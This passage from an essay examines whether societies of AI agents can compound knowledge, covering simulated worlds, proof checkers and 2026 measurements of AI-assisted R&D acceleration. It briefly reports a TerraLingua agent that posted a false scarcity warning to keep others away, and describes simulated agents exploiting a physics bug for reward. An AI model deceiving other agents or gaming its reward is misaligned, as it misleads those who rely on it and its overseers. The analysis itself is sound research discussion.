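Knowledge can also change as it passes along a chain, even if no agent has learned anything. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studies chains in which each model rewrites the previous one's text. It calls the point towards which the texts may converge an "attractor" and rates its strength from 0 to 1. If each rewriting closed 30 percent of the remaining distance, for example, only about 3 percent of the original difference would be left after ten, and the last text would depend almost entirely on the models' habits.

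Such drift can look like progress. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The agents may have learned from success, but newcomers may also have leaned towards more or less cooperative strategies regardless of what had worked before. A control group with randomly chosen survivors would help to distinguish these explanations.

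Checking by peers offers limited protection against mistakes that the peers share. Suppose three checkers each accept 80 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, and half of all solutions are wrong. If their errors are independent, only about 0.2 percent of the solutions that all three accept will be wrong. But if 5 percent of the wrong solutions rest on a misconception that all the models share, so that all three checkers accept them, the figure rises to about 9 percent. Models that train on the accepted solutions then become more likely to repeat the mistake.

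Notes that nobody checks are even less reliable. One agent in *TerraLingua* left a warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others away. An honest mistake would have misled later readers just as much.

### How many generations a test would need

None of these experiments shows exponential growth, and most could not have detected it. In the chains of people, the number of levels completed rose by about 7.6 percent of its starting value per generation. At that rate, the eighth players would have completed about 31 levels if growth was linear and about 33 if it was exponential. The standard error of the measured rise is about three levels over that period, so the data fit either kind of growth.

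OpenKAGE provides the most informative curve, in which the number of skills available to each agent rose almost linearly to about 132 by day 30. Agents used this library heavily, and over 60 percent of the skills they called came from other agents. Yet they did not write new skills any faster as the library grew, which corresponds to a p of about 0 in the growth equation. Later skills may have been more valuable than earlier ones, so capability could have followed a different curve.

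The sharing group in Group-Evolving Agents improved faster in the middle and later rounds. Weng and colleagues suggest that the group had by then collected enough varied discoveries to combine, which would be a sign of compounding. But the later rounds also used the stronger model, which could also explain the faster improvement. POLIS improved over its rounds and then levelled off.

The number of generations needed depends on how much each generation adds. Suppose researchers can measure a population's knowledge to within about 10 percent, and trust a difference between two curves only if it is at least 30 percent. The square-root case in the table is growth with p = 0.5.

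| Gain in the first generation | Generations to tell exponential from linear | Generations to tell exponential from the square-root case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 26 |
| 2% | 47 | 62 |

These figures are minimums because they assume researchers know the initial gain exactly. Recognizing a ceiling can take longer. If growth starts at 10 percent per generation and the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the slowdown takes about 18 generations to become equally clear.

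The measure must also be able to reach almost four times its starting level, because only then is exponential growth clearly distinguishable from the square-root case. POLIS's models started at 41.5 percent on tests with a maximum of 100, so their scores could not have risen that far. Group-Evolving Agents ran for enough rounds to detect fast exponential growth, at a cost of about $13,000 per method on SWE-bench Verified, but its scores had the same maximum and the model changed partway through. A convincing test would keep one model throughout, use tasks without a top score, and run several chains for 30 generations or more alongside a single agent with the same total budget.

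## What agents can learn inside a simulated world

A test can have no top score only if its world contains enough to learn. Premise 4 requires such a world, along with a way to tell correct from incorrect, and premise 6 requires that the lessons also apply outside it. A closed simulation, which receives nothing from outside once it is running, can satisfy one premise without satisfying the other.

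Agents in a closed simulated world can work out the consequences of its rules, including surprising ones, but they cannot discover facts about the outside that nobody put in. If programmers build a world with water, wood and gravity, its agents may invent a boat that the programmers never thought of, because the rules for water and wood imply that boats float. But if nobody has programmed how copper conducts electricity, the agents will never find out, however many generations pass. Hutter similarly argues that isolated agents that knew the computation behind their world would have no theory of everything left to find, and that discovering new physics would be "harder or impossible" for them.

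### Noughts and crosses, chess and richer worlds

Hutter's simplest example is a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. The game has 5,478 possible positions, so a program can work out the best move in each almost instantly. After that, no agent can play better, however many generations follow.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. But there are roughly 10^44 chess positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need about 200 million times the age of the universe to check them all. Agents in a chess world could therefore improve for a very long time, getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

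The real world is far richer than chess, but intelligence still has a maximum on the formal measure that Hutter uses. The measure combines an agent's performance in all worlds that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all worlds of 2^(−L) × V

V is the agent's expected score in a world, and L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that world. A world that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The result always lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the maximum, but no computer can run AIXI, so real agents can only approach it.

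Taken at face value, a maximum rules out an endless intelligence explosion, but it does not show how far above people an agent could score. If people score 0.9, the best possible agent scores only 11 percent higher, but if they score 0.001, it scores a thousand times as high. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but cannot rule it out. He sees no good reason why the increase in intelligence from worms to dogs to people should end with us.

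The ceiling on skill in a game can be at human level or far above it. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, the best program was rated 3,545 in 2023 and the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2,839, according to *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from 100 games against the program.

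The size of an improvement also depends on the scale used to measure it. If I is a program's skill at chess and 1 is perfect play, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 is an improvement of under 1 percent, but it is a tenfold improvement if skill is measured as 1/(1 − I). Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, but adds that a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive among near-perfect competitors.

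### What supplies the truth

Simulated worlds also differ in how agents can tell discoveries from mistakes:

| World | What decides if a result is right | What agents can find | How they can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Consequences of the axioms | Proving a statement nobody meant |
| Game or physical simulator | Rules that programmers wrote | Consequences of those rules | Exploiting or believing errors in the rules |
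| Learned world model | Patterns in recordings of the outside | Whatever the recordings contain | Trusting guesses where the recordings run out |

### Mathematics with a proof checker

Formal mathematics is the best evidence that a closed world can contain a great deal to learn. Its axioms already imply every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them, yet people have worked for centuries to find those theorems. No program can settle every mathematical statement, so even with unlimited time, a computer could not find a perfect strategy for mathematics, though it could find one for chess.

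In 2026, AI systems proved several of the field's major open conjectures. One was VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication.

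Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least about

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The power of n on the right keeps rising as the table grows, so the number of steps eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so a wide gap remains for later work to close.

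Lean has checked a version of both proofs. 张 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), ranks the result as the most important in complexity theory so far this year. For this one theorem, AI meets the strictest interpretation of "beyond biological intelligence", because nobody had known the proof.

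Another result shows how hard it is to judge from past progress where the limit lies. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables takes about n^ω steps, and the school method has an ω of 3. The record fell only from about 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371 in August 2026, so little further improvement seemed possible. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that nothing lower is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the answer was 2.

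OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers also shows the checker's value. Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of them have since failed because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement but reject any proof of it. A true but unintended statement is more dangerous, because Lean would also accept its proof. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not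 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A society of agents that selected results only by whether Lean accepted them could fill its library with unintended theorems.

A checker also supplies no ideas. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's AI solved under a tenth of the problems it received for that release. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, while Aaronson thinks a proof could come at any time. They agree on the rules and on what would count as success, but they still cannot say how far away the next discovery is.

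These results are weaker evidence about isolated societies, because the AI systems inherited methods from human mathematics rather than starting from axioms alone. Anthropic's proof uses a variant of an existing tool called Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, and both proofs end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proofs show that a closed world can have both room for discovery and a verifier, but not that agents cut off from human knowledge would have found these proofs.

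A proof found inside a computer is equally valid outside it, so mathematics has no transfer problem in that sense. But the result may have few uses. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, VP ≠ VNP is of interest mostly to complexity theorists for now. People may also struggle to learn from such results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the day after OpenAI's October release, almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by anyone yet.

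### Simulators with mistakes in them

Programmers sometimes make mistakes when they write the rules of a game or physical simulator. Suppose a simulated robot earns points for distance, and a bug gives it a small push whenever its foot sinks into the floor. Agents may learn to vibrate across the ground instead of walking. Later generations will inherit and refine the trick, and their scores will rise. Because the trick earns points, the problem can't be detected from the score alone, and recognizing it requires some knowledge of how real floors behave.

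Agents can also reach wrong conclusions without looking for loopholes. For example, simulated chemists might study a reaction whose speed is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier that molecules have to cross, T is the temperature and R is a known constant. If the real barrier is 60 kilojoules per mole but a programmer typed 50, the simulated reaction runs 55 times as fast as the real one at 27°C.

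The chemists cannot discover this from inside their world. If a single measurement of the barrier is typically off by 5, the average of 100 measurements is off by about 0.5 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.05. Each generation that adds to the data becomes more certain that the barrier is 50. Their successors become experts in a chemistry that does not exist outside the simulation. They design factories around that figure and develop theories to explain it, and their predictions keep coming true.

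Some of what the agents learned would still be useful outside the simulation, such as how to plan an experiment or analyse noisy data. But their factories would be far too small, since a batch they expected to finish in an hour would take more than two days.

### Worlds learned from recordings

A learned world model picks up how a world behaves from data, so nobody has to write its rules. Google DeepMind (2024) trained Genie 2 on a large collection of videos, from which it learned to simulate the results of actions such as jumping and swimming. Genie 3, a later learned world model, generated worlds in which SIMA 2 practised.

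A simulated world learned from video is less closed than a game, because it starts with information about the real world that no programmer had to understand. An agent might learn a pattern that appears in thousands of videos but that no viewer had noticed. Once training ends, though, the model receives no new facts about the real world. If the agent tries something that no video covered, the picture the model produces is a guess.

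The guesses can look convincing. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie 3 could initially sustain only a few minutes of interaction and did not render real places with perfect geographic accuracy. Its successor, introduced in October in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), adds sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. Greater realism makes a world more useful for practice, but a smoother video of an untested chemical reaction is not better evidence of what the reaction would do. Recordings can also mislead. One reader of Understanding AI worried that an AI acting as another AI's "game master" would treat fiction as truth when a situation is more common in films than in life.

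### The demand for real-world data

Lee's general objection, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, is that accurate simulation needs a lot of real-world data. Simulation therefore can't replace collecting that data. To build a world in which agents could discover how a new alloy behaves, programmers would already need to know a good deal about how such alloys behave.

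In the companion essay on chess, Lee writes that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. A simulator that reduced the list to 16 would have saved 99 percent of the tests. But it could rank the materials properly only if somebody had already measured how similar ones respond to heat and current. Lee says the same of military plans and new products, which depend on how enemies and customers react.

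Lee also expected AI performance on many tasks to plateau near human level, as systems reached the frontier of human knowledge. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks would gain little from another 180. The proofs of 2026 contradict this expectation in mathematics, where an AI system can go past the frontier by reasoning and have a checker confirm the result. Lee's argument remains strong for questions that people or AI systems can answer only by measuring something.

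Early chess programs relied on human rules of thumb, but AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself for nine hours, which shows that computation can produce knowledge. A reader of the essay argued that physics also follows fairly simple rules and so differs from chess only in size. But the rules of chess are complete and take almost no computing power to apply, while exact calculations from the laws of physics are feasible only for small systems. Simulators therefore use approximations with measured constants, like the barrier that the programmer mistyped.

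The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Lee a better answer: a more intelligent system might search a larger range of designs and choose one that works whatever the unknown constants are, much as Lego bricks click together without measurement. If a material's strength is somewhere between 80 and 120, engineers can build a bridge that needs a strength of 50 without testing the material first, but they would have to test it for a bridge that needs exactly 100. Choosing such designs reduces the number of experiments, but the designer must still know roughly how uncertain the constants are. The simulated chemists would have thought a factory safe if it could cope with any barrier between 49 and 51, but it would have failed at 60.

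### Worlds that keep changing

Supporters of simulation can also let the simulated world change. Clune's proposal, for example, includes software that keeps generating new environments as the agents improve. This deals well with the lack of room to improve that ended progress in most of the experiments with small agents. It does less to make what agents learn true of the real world, because a million generated laboratories that all use the wrong energy barrier contain no more information about the real barrier than one does. New tasks can still teach agents general skills, such as how to explore an unfamiliar place.

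Cameron (2026), in *Our Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and proposes worlds that learn along with their inhabitants. Cameron compares a fixed game to a world where no energy source beyond fire is possible, which limits what its civilization can discover. The essay comes from Odyssey, a company that makes world models and so has an interest in the conclusion.

Odyssey's main evidence is a system called PROWL-1. Its agents explore video games in search of situations that a world model predicts badly, and each failure becomes training data. As the model improves, finding the next failure takes more capable agents, so the difficulty rises automatically. This is a good way to collect a limited amount of data, because the examples come from where the model is weakest. But the corrections come from the games, which lie outside the model. If an agent and a world model trained only on each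 other, they could end up sharing the same errors.

Rivals and teammates can also supply new challenges. In another Odyssey experiment, five agents in the strategy game StarCraft II started out scattered and disorganized. They then learned to group together, to concentrate their fire and finally to attack in formation, although nobody had programmed these tactics. Whenever one agent in a shared world improves, the others face a new problem, so they need not run out of tasks. They mostly learn about each other and the rules of the game, as they would in chess.

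### Occasional contact with the outside

The most convincing reply to Lee is to let agents occasionally check their simulation against real experiments. Even a few experiments can correct large errors. The simulated chemists would need only one real trial to find that their reaction was 55 times slower than they expected, a gap far too large to blame on chance.

One trial would not tell the chemists why. The energy barrier might be higher than they thought, or the molecules might collide less often than in the simulation. A second trial at 227°C would distinguish these explanations. At that temperature, the real reaction should be only 11 times slower than expected if the barrier is wrong, but still 55 times slower if the collision rate is. The chemists could design this test entirely inside the simulation, since it follows from the formula, and would need the outside world only for the results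 of the two trials.

On this view, agents use a simulation to work out which experiments are worth doing, which saves a lot of time when real experiments are slow. The agents are then no longer in a closed world, and their progress depends partly on how quickly results arrive from outside. How many real experiments they need depends on how many of their assumptions are wrong. Two trials are enough to correct one wrong constant, but a model of a living cell may contain thousands of uncertain constants that affect each other.

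### From simulation to robots

Robots provide a direct test of premise 6, because a controller that works only in simulation soon fails on real hardware. A robot that learns to walk on simulated floors with a friction coefficient of 0.8 may fall over on a polished floor where it is 0.4. Engineers therefore use domain randomization, which means varying the friction during training, perhaps from 0.3 to 1, along with the robot's weight and motor delays. The agent must learn a gait that works across the whole range, and the real floor only has to lie somewhere within it. This applies the same idea as Bostrom's robust designs and has a similar drawback, since a gait that is safe on every floor is usually slower than one tuned to a particular floor.

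The method works well for walking, and by 2025 engineers had extended it from four-legged robots to humanoid ones. They can also correct the simulator by recording how a real robot's movements differ from the simulated ones.

Varying a simulation does not help with what it leaves out. Another reader of Understanding AI observed that machines have washed and dried clothes for decades, but no affordable machine folds them yet. Cloth bends and slips in so many ways that it is much harder to simulate than a rigid leg on a hard floor. Learned world models might help, because videos show plenty of cloth. Cameron wrote in July 2026 that "the earliest signs" of robots benefiting from experience generated by such models were already visible, but gave no measurements.

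Even the successes with walking support only part of premise 6. A robot that learns to walk in simulation has worked out what known mechanics implies for its own body. This skill is useful, and simulation spares the robot thousands of real falls. But the programmers already knew the mechanics, so the fact that the skill transfers to a real robot gives little reason to think that simulated agents could discover new facts about the physical world.

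## Computing power, faster generations and the record of recent AI models

Agents may learn things that hold outside their simulation but learn them too slowly to matter. Premise 5, on speed and computing power, converts growth per generation into growth per year, which can completely change the shape of the growth curve.

Two hypothetical societies of agents each start with 100 facts. The first society's knowledge grows linearly, by ten facts per generation. Its first generation takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The second society's knowledge grows exponentially, by 10 percent per generation. Its first generation takes a day, but each later one needs twice as much computation as the one before, on a computer that never gets faster.

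| Generations completed | Linear gains, halving time: time taken | Facts | Exponential gains, doubling cost: time taken | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.3 months | 150 | 31 days | 161 |
| 10 | just under 24 months | 200 | 2.8 years | 259 |
| 20 | just under 24 months | 300 | about 2,900 years | 673 |

To an outside observer, the linear society's growth looks explosive. It gains 10 facts a year at first, then 20, then 40, and over 5,000 a year by the tenth generation. In theory, it fits infinitely many generations into two years, so its knowledge passes any given level before the two years are up. But one second before the end, it has completed only 25 generations and knows 350 facts, and the remaining growth would take place in generations too short for any computer to run.

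The exponential society looks stagnant, and only its owners can change that. If they double its computing power every year, it can sustain one generation a year, and its stock of knowledge grows by 10 percent a year for as long as they keep paying for the doubling.

A faster computer doesn't shorten every part of a generation. If the agents in the linear society have to wait a week for a real experiment in every generation, no generation can take less than a week, and in the long run they gain about 520 facts a year.

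### The doubling series

The best-known argument for ever shorter generations concerns computer chips. Hutter credits it to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers put in two years of work. Once AI systems do that research on the computers they are improving, two years of work takes less and less calendar time. AI systems as good as human researchers need two years for the next doubling. They then run twice as fast and need one year for the doubling after that, then six months, and so on:

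2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times as fast, and a day and a half of the four years remains. This is the case p = 2 in the growth equation.

The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but in chip research each doubling between 1971 and 2014 took about 14 percent more work than the last. Including this increase lengthens the series only slightly, from 4 years to 4.7, because each doubling then takes 57 percent as long as the one before instead of 50 percent.

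A more fragile assumption is that all the work is thinking. If engineers also need six months to manufacture each new chip, successive doublings take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, but never less than six months. Growth then settles into an exponential with a doubling time of about six months, which is still extremely fast but never reaches infinity.

In Hutter's scenario, the simulated agents send blueprints to factories in the physical world, where machines build the computers that run the agents. The doubling series therefore depends on the agents having very good connections to the outside world, and a closed simulation would have to speed up by other means.

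### A faster world is not a more intelligent one

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly. The clearest case is a virtual world whose owners speed up everything in it equally. The inhabitants would not notice, because their thoughts would speed up as much as their surroundings. If they could see outside, the rest of the universe would appear to slow down.

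A thousandfold speed-up of this kind would cut the time for 100 generations from 100 days to 2.4 hours. The people outside would get the same results sooner, which may be very valuable to them. But if the agents had stopped improving by generation 100 in the slow world, they would also have stopped by that generation in the fast one.

Speeding up only the agents lets them think longer about each observation. Hutter expects this to lead to better decisions, though perhaps only up to a limit, because a given amount of information supports only so many conclusions. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the agents more information per decision but less time to think about it. In either case, the agents benefit only if their algorithms use the extra time or information well. Many search and planning methods give better answers with more computation, but in realistic learning problems those answers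 tend to stop improving before they reach the best one.

With fixed computing power, the society has to trade the number of agents against their speed. A computer that can run 1,000 agents at normal speed can run ten of them a hundred times faster, but only by stopping the other 990. Hutter expects such a society to keep producing inventions, art and fashions, and perhaps go through sudden upheavals. He thinks an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" even if the society's algorithms improve, but this is a judgement that he doesn't derive.

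Hutter has since contributed to a bolder forecast that does not assume a fixed amount of computing power. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by a team of 14 that includes Hutter and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. According to 新智元's Chinese news article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the paper's central claim is that superintelligence would arrive even if no single model ever got better than a person, provided that computing power kept growing. If the number of copies of a human-level system grew tenfold every year, 1,000 copies would become 100 million in five years. The paper's claim goes further than Hutter did in 2012, when he doubted that larger numbers would add up to greater intelligence. It does not contradict his view of a society with fixed computing power, because such a society could never run the 100 million copies.

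### Getting more from the same computer

The best reason to question Hutter's judgement is that AI algorithms have become far more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a fixed computer could do after ten years what would have taken 1,024 such computers at the start. Hutter anticipated part of this objection, and would call a new algorithm that gives the same answers in less time faster but not more intelligent. But developers usually use the saved computation for a larger model or a longer training run, which gives different and better answers.

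Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that estimates of gains in efficiency rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions would change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation a developer uses.

That second point supports Hutter. A training method might save 10 percent of the computation for a small model and 90 percent for a very large one. A company that moved from small models to large ones would record a tenfold gain in efficiency, while a society limited to a small computer would save only 10 percent with the same method. Part of what looks like better software therefore comes from using bigger computers, and can't be relied on where the computer stays the same.

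Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. This is more encouraging for the generational argument, because one generation can leave data to the next, and keeping it takes no extra chips. How far this helps depends on how much of the better data comes from earlier models and how much from human experts. No AI company has held its computing power constant for years, so Hutter's claim remains untested. The measurements are compatible with large gains on a fixed computer, but they don't show that those gains would lead to further gains.

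### AI models that help to build AI models

AI companies' successive models are the largest real case of software helping to build its successors, with each release counting as one generation. Each model writes code for the next one, generates some of its training data, and runs and debugs experiments. Human researchers, new human data and new chips also contribute to every generation, so this is a much less pure case of inheritance between agents than the simulations with a maze or a grid of cities. It is also the only case in which agents have become capable enough to do research.

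METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had found the same tenfold yearly growth, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

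Time horizons mostly describe software tasks whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two results from METR's trials of tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mathematics and other fields showed the same division, which matters here because a large part of research is judging what to try next.

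Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen linearly for two years, by about 14 points a year. On 11 November its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend by scoring 174, five points above the previous record of 169. At the usual rate, a five-point gain takes about four months. Over much the same period, the index rose linearly while time horizons rose exponentially, so neither trend alone shows how capability itself grows.

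In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked directly for acceleration and found it on three measures, all dominated by programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test on which models had no access to external tools, although that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Companies had focused their training on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so the acceleration may reflect that focus more than a general change of pace.

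Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code in May 2026. The essay compares research to an engineer's career, which moves from fixing a specified fault to designing an approach to a goal, and finally to deciding which problems are worth working on. It describes the lack of this last ability as the gap between today's models and one that could design its own successor.

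Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more demanding measure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Claude led 26 percent of this work at Anthropic in August, under human supervision. The share had been under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

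A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months means the share doubled at least every five or six weeks. It can double fewer than two more times before reaching 100 percent, so its growth has to follow an S-shaped curve even if capability keeps growing exponentially. The share also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent as before, research would go only 35 percent faster. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the effect could be larger.

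In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

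Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. According to Faisal's account of the interview in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate data and debug, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself. The faster schedule consisted of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. These were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they hardly count as four generations.

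The two statements may both be true. If ideas get harder to find every year, a company needs more and more help just to stay on its old trend. AI could supply that help, and so be a major factor in the gains, without progress accelerating.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps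 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

The figure of 1.9 is only a rough estimate, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

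Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures, that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is more cautious about how far the result applies to messy real-world work, but adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

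Progress compounds only if it accelerates repeatedly. A single acceleration could come from a tool that doubles researchers' productivity once. Suppose an index gained 14 points last year and 28 this year. It will gain 28 points in each of the next two years if the boost happened only once, but 56 and then 112 if the pace doubles annually. Both explanations fit the first two years, and METR's data cover only one year since the change.

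### Telling knowledge from investment

Before METR's report, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four possible explanations for Anthropic's jump in 2026. The company had been behind on the index and may have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of training computation, since Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, and that would only have brought later progress forward. Its models may have learned general skills for working as agents, which would help on every test of that kind. Or AI may have made its researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun. Todd didn't think at the time that a feedback loop explained the jump. METR's judgement points towards one, or at least towards its first step, in which AI makes researchers more productive.

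METR's statement about computation covers less than it seems to, because it concerns only final training runs. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that before the final run, companies also use computation for experiments at many scales, synthetic data, and models they never release. A company could expand all of this work without changing how fast its final training runs grow.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did so. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computation to test them with. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

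software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress is 46 percent faster. If research computation also doubles, progress is twice as fast. AI then accounts for 46 points of the 100-point increase, and Tadepalli likewise puts its share at under half. Separating the effects of labour and computation is essential to the generational argument, because greater knowledge doesn't by itself give agents more chips. Arguably, AI still deserves some credit for the extra computation, since the company bought it because of AI.

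Even the steady exponential rise in time horizons needs this kind of scrutiny, because companies were increasing their spending on chips, data and staff every year, like the owners of the society whose generations kept doubling in cost. If p were well below 1, exponentially growing inputs would be expected to produce growth at a constant exponential rate.

To separate the two causes, a company could give half of its research teams the newest model and the other half a model from a year earlier, allow every team the same amount of computation, and count the improvements each half finds. Repeating this with several generations of models would give an estimate of p. If doubling what the models know raised the number of improvements by 74 percent, p would be 0.8. None of the measurements from 2026 holds effort constant in this way.

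A slowdown in the growth of computing power may provide a cruder test of how much accumulated knowledge contributes to AI progress. The leading companies have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because others held most of those chips. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so it can't keep multiplying for long. If progress holds its pace when the growth of computing power slows, accumulated knowledge must be contributing more than it appears to now.

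The effects of spending and feedback are hard to separate, partly because investors expect the feedback. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called the AI build-out a bet on recursive self-improvement and conceded that current revenue can't justify it. The belief that AI will soon improve itself raises spending, which speeds up progress, and that progress then looks like evidence for the belief.

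### A model of software feedback

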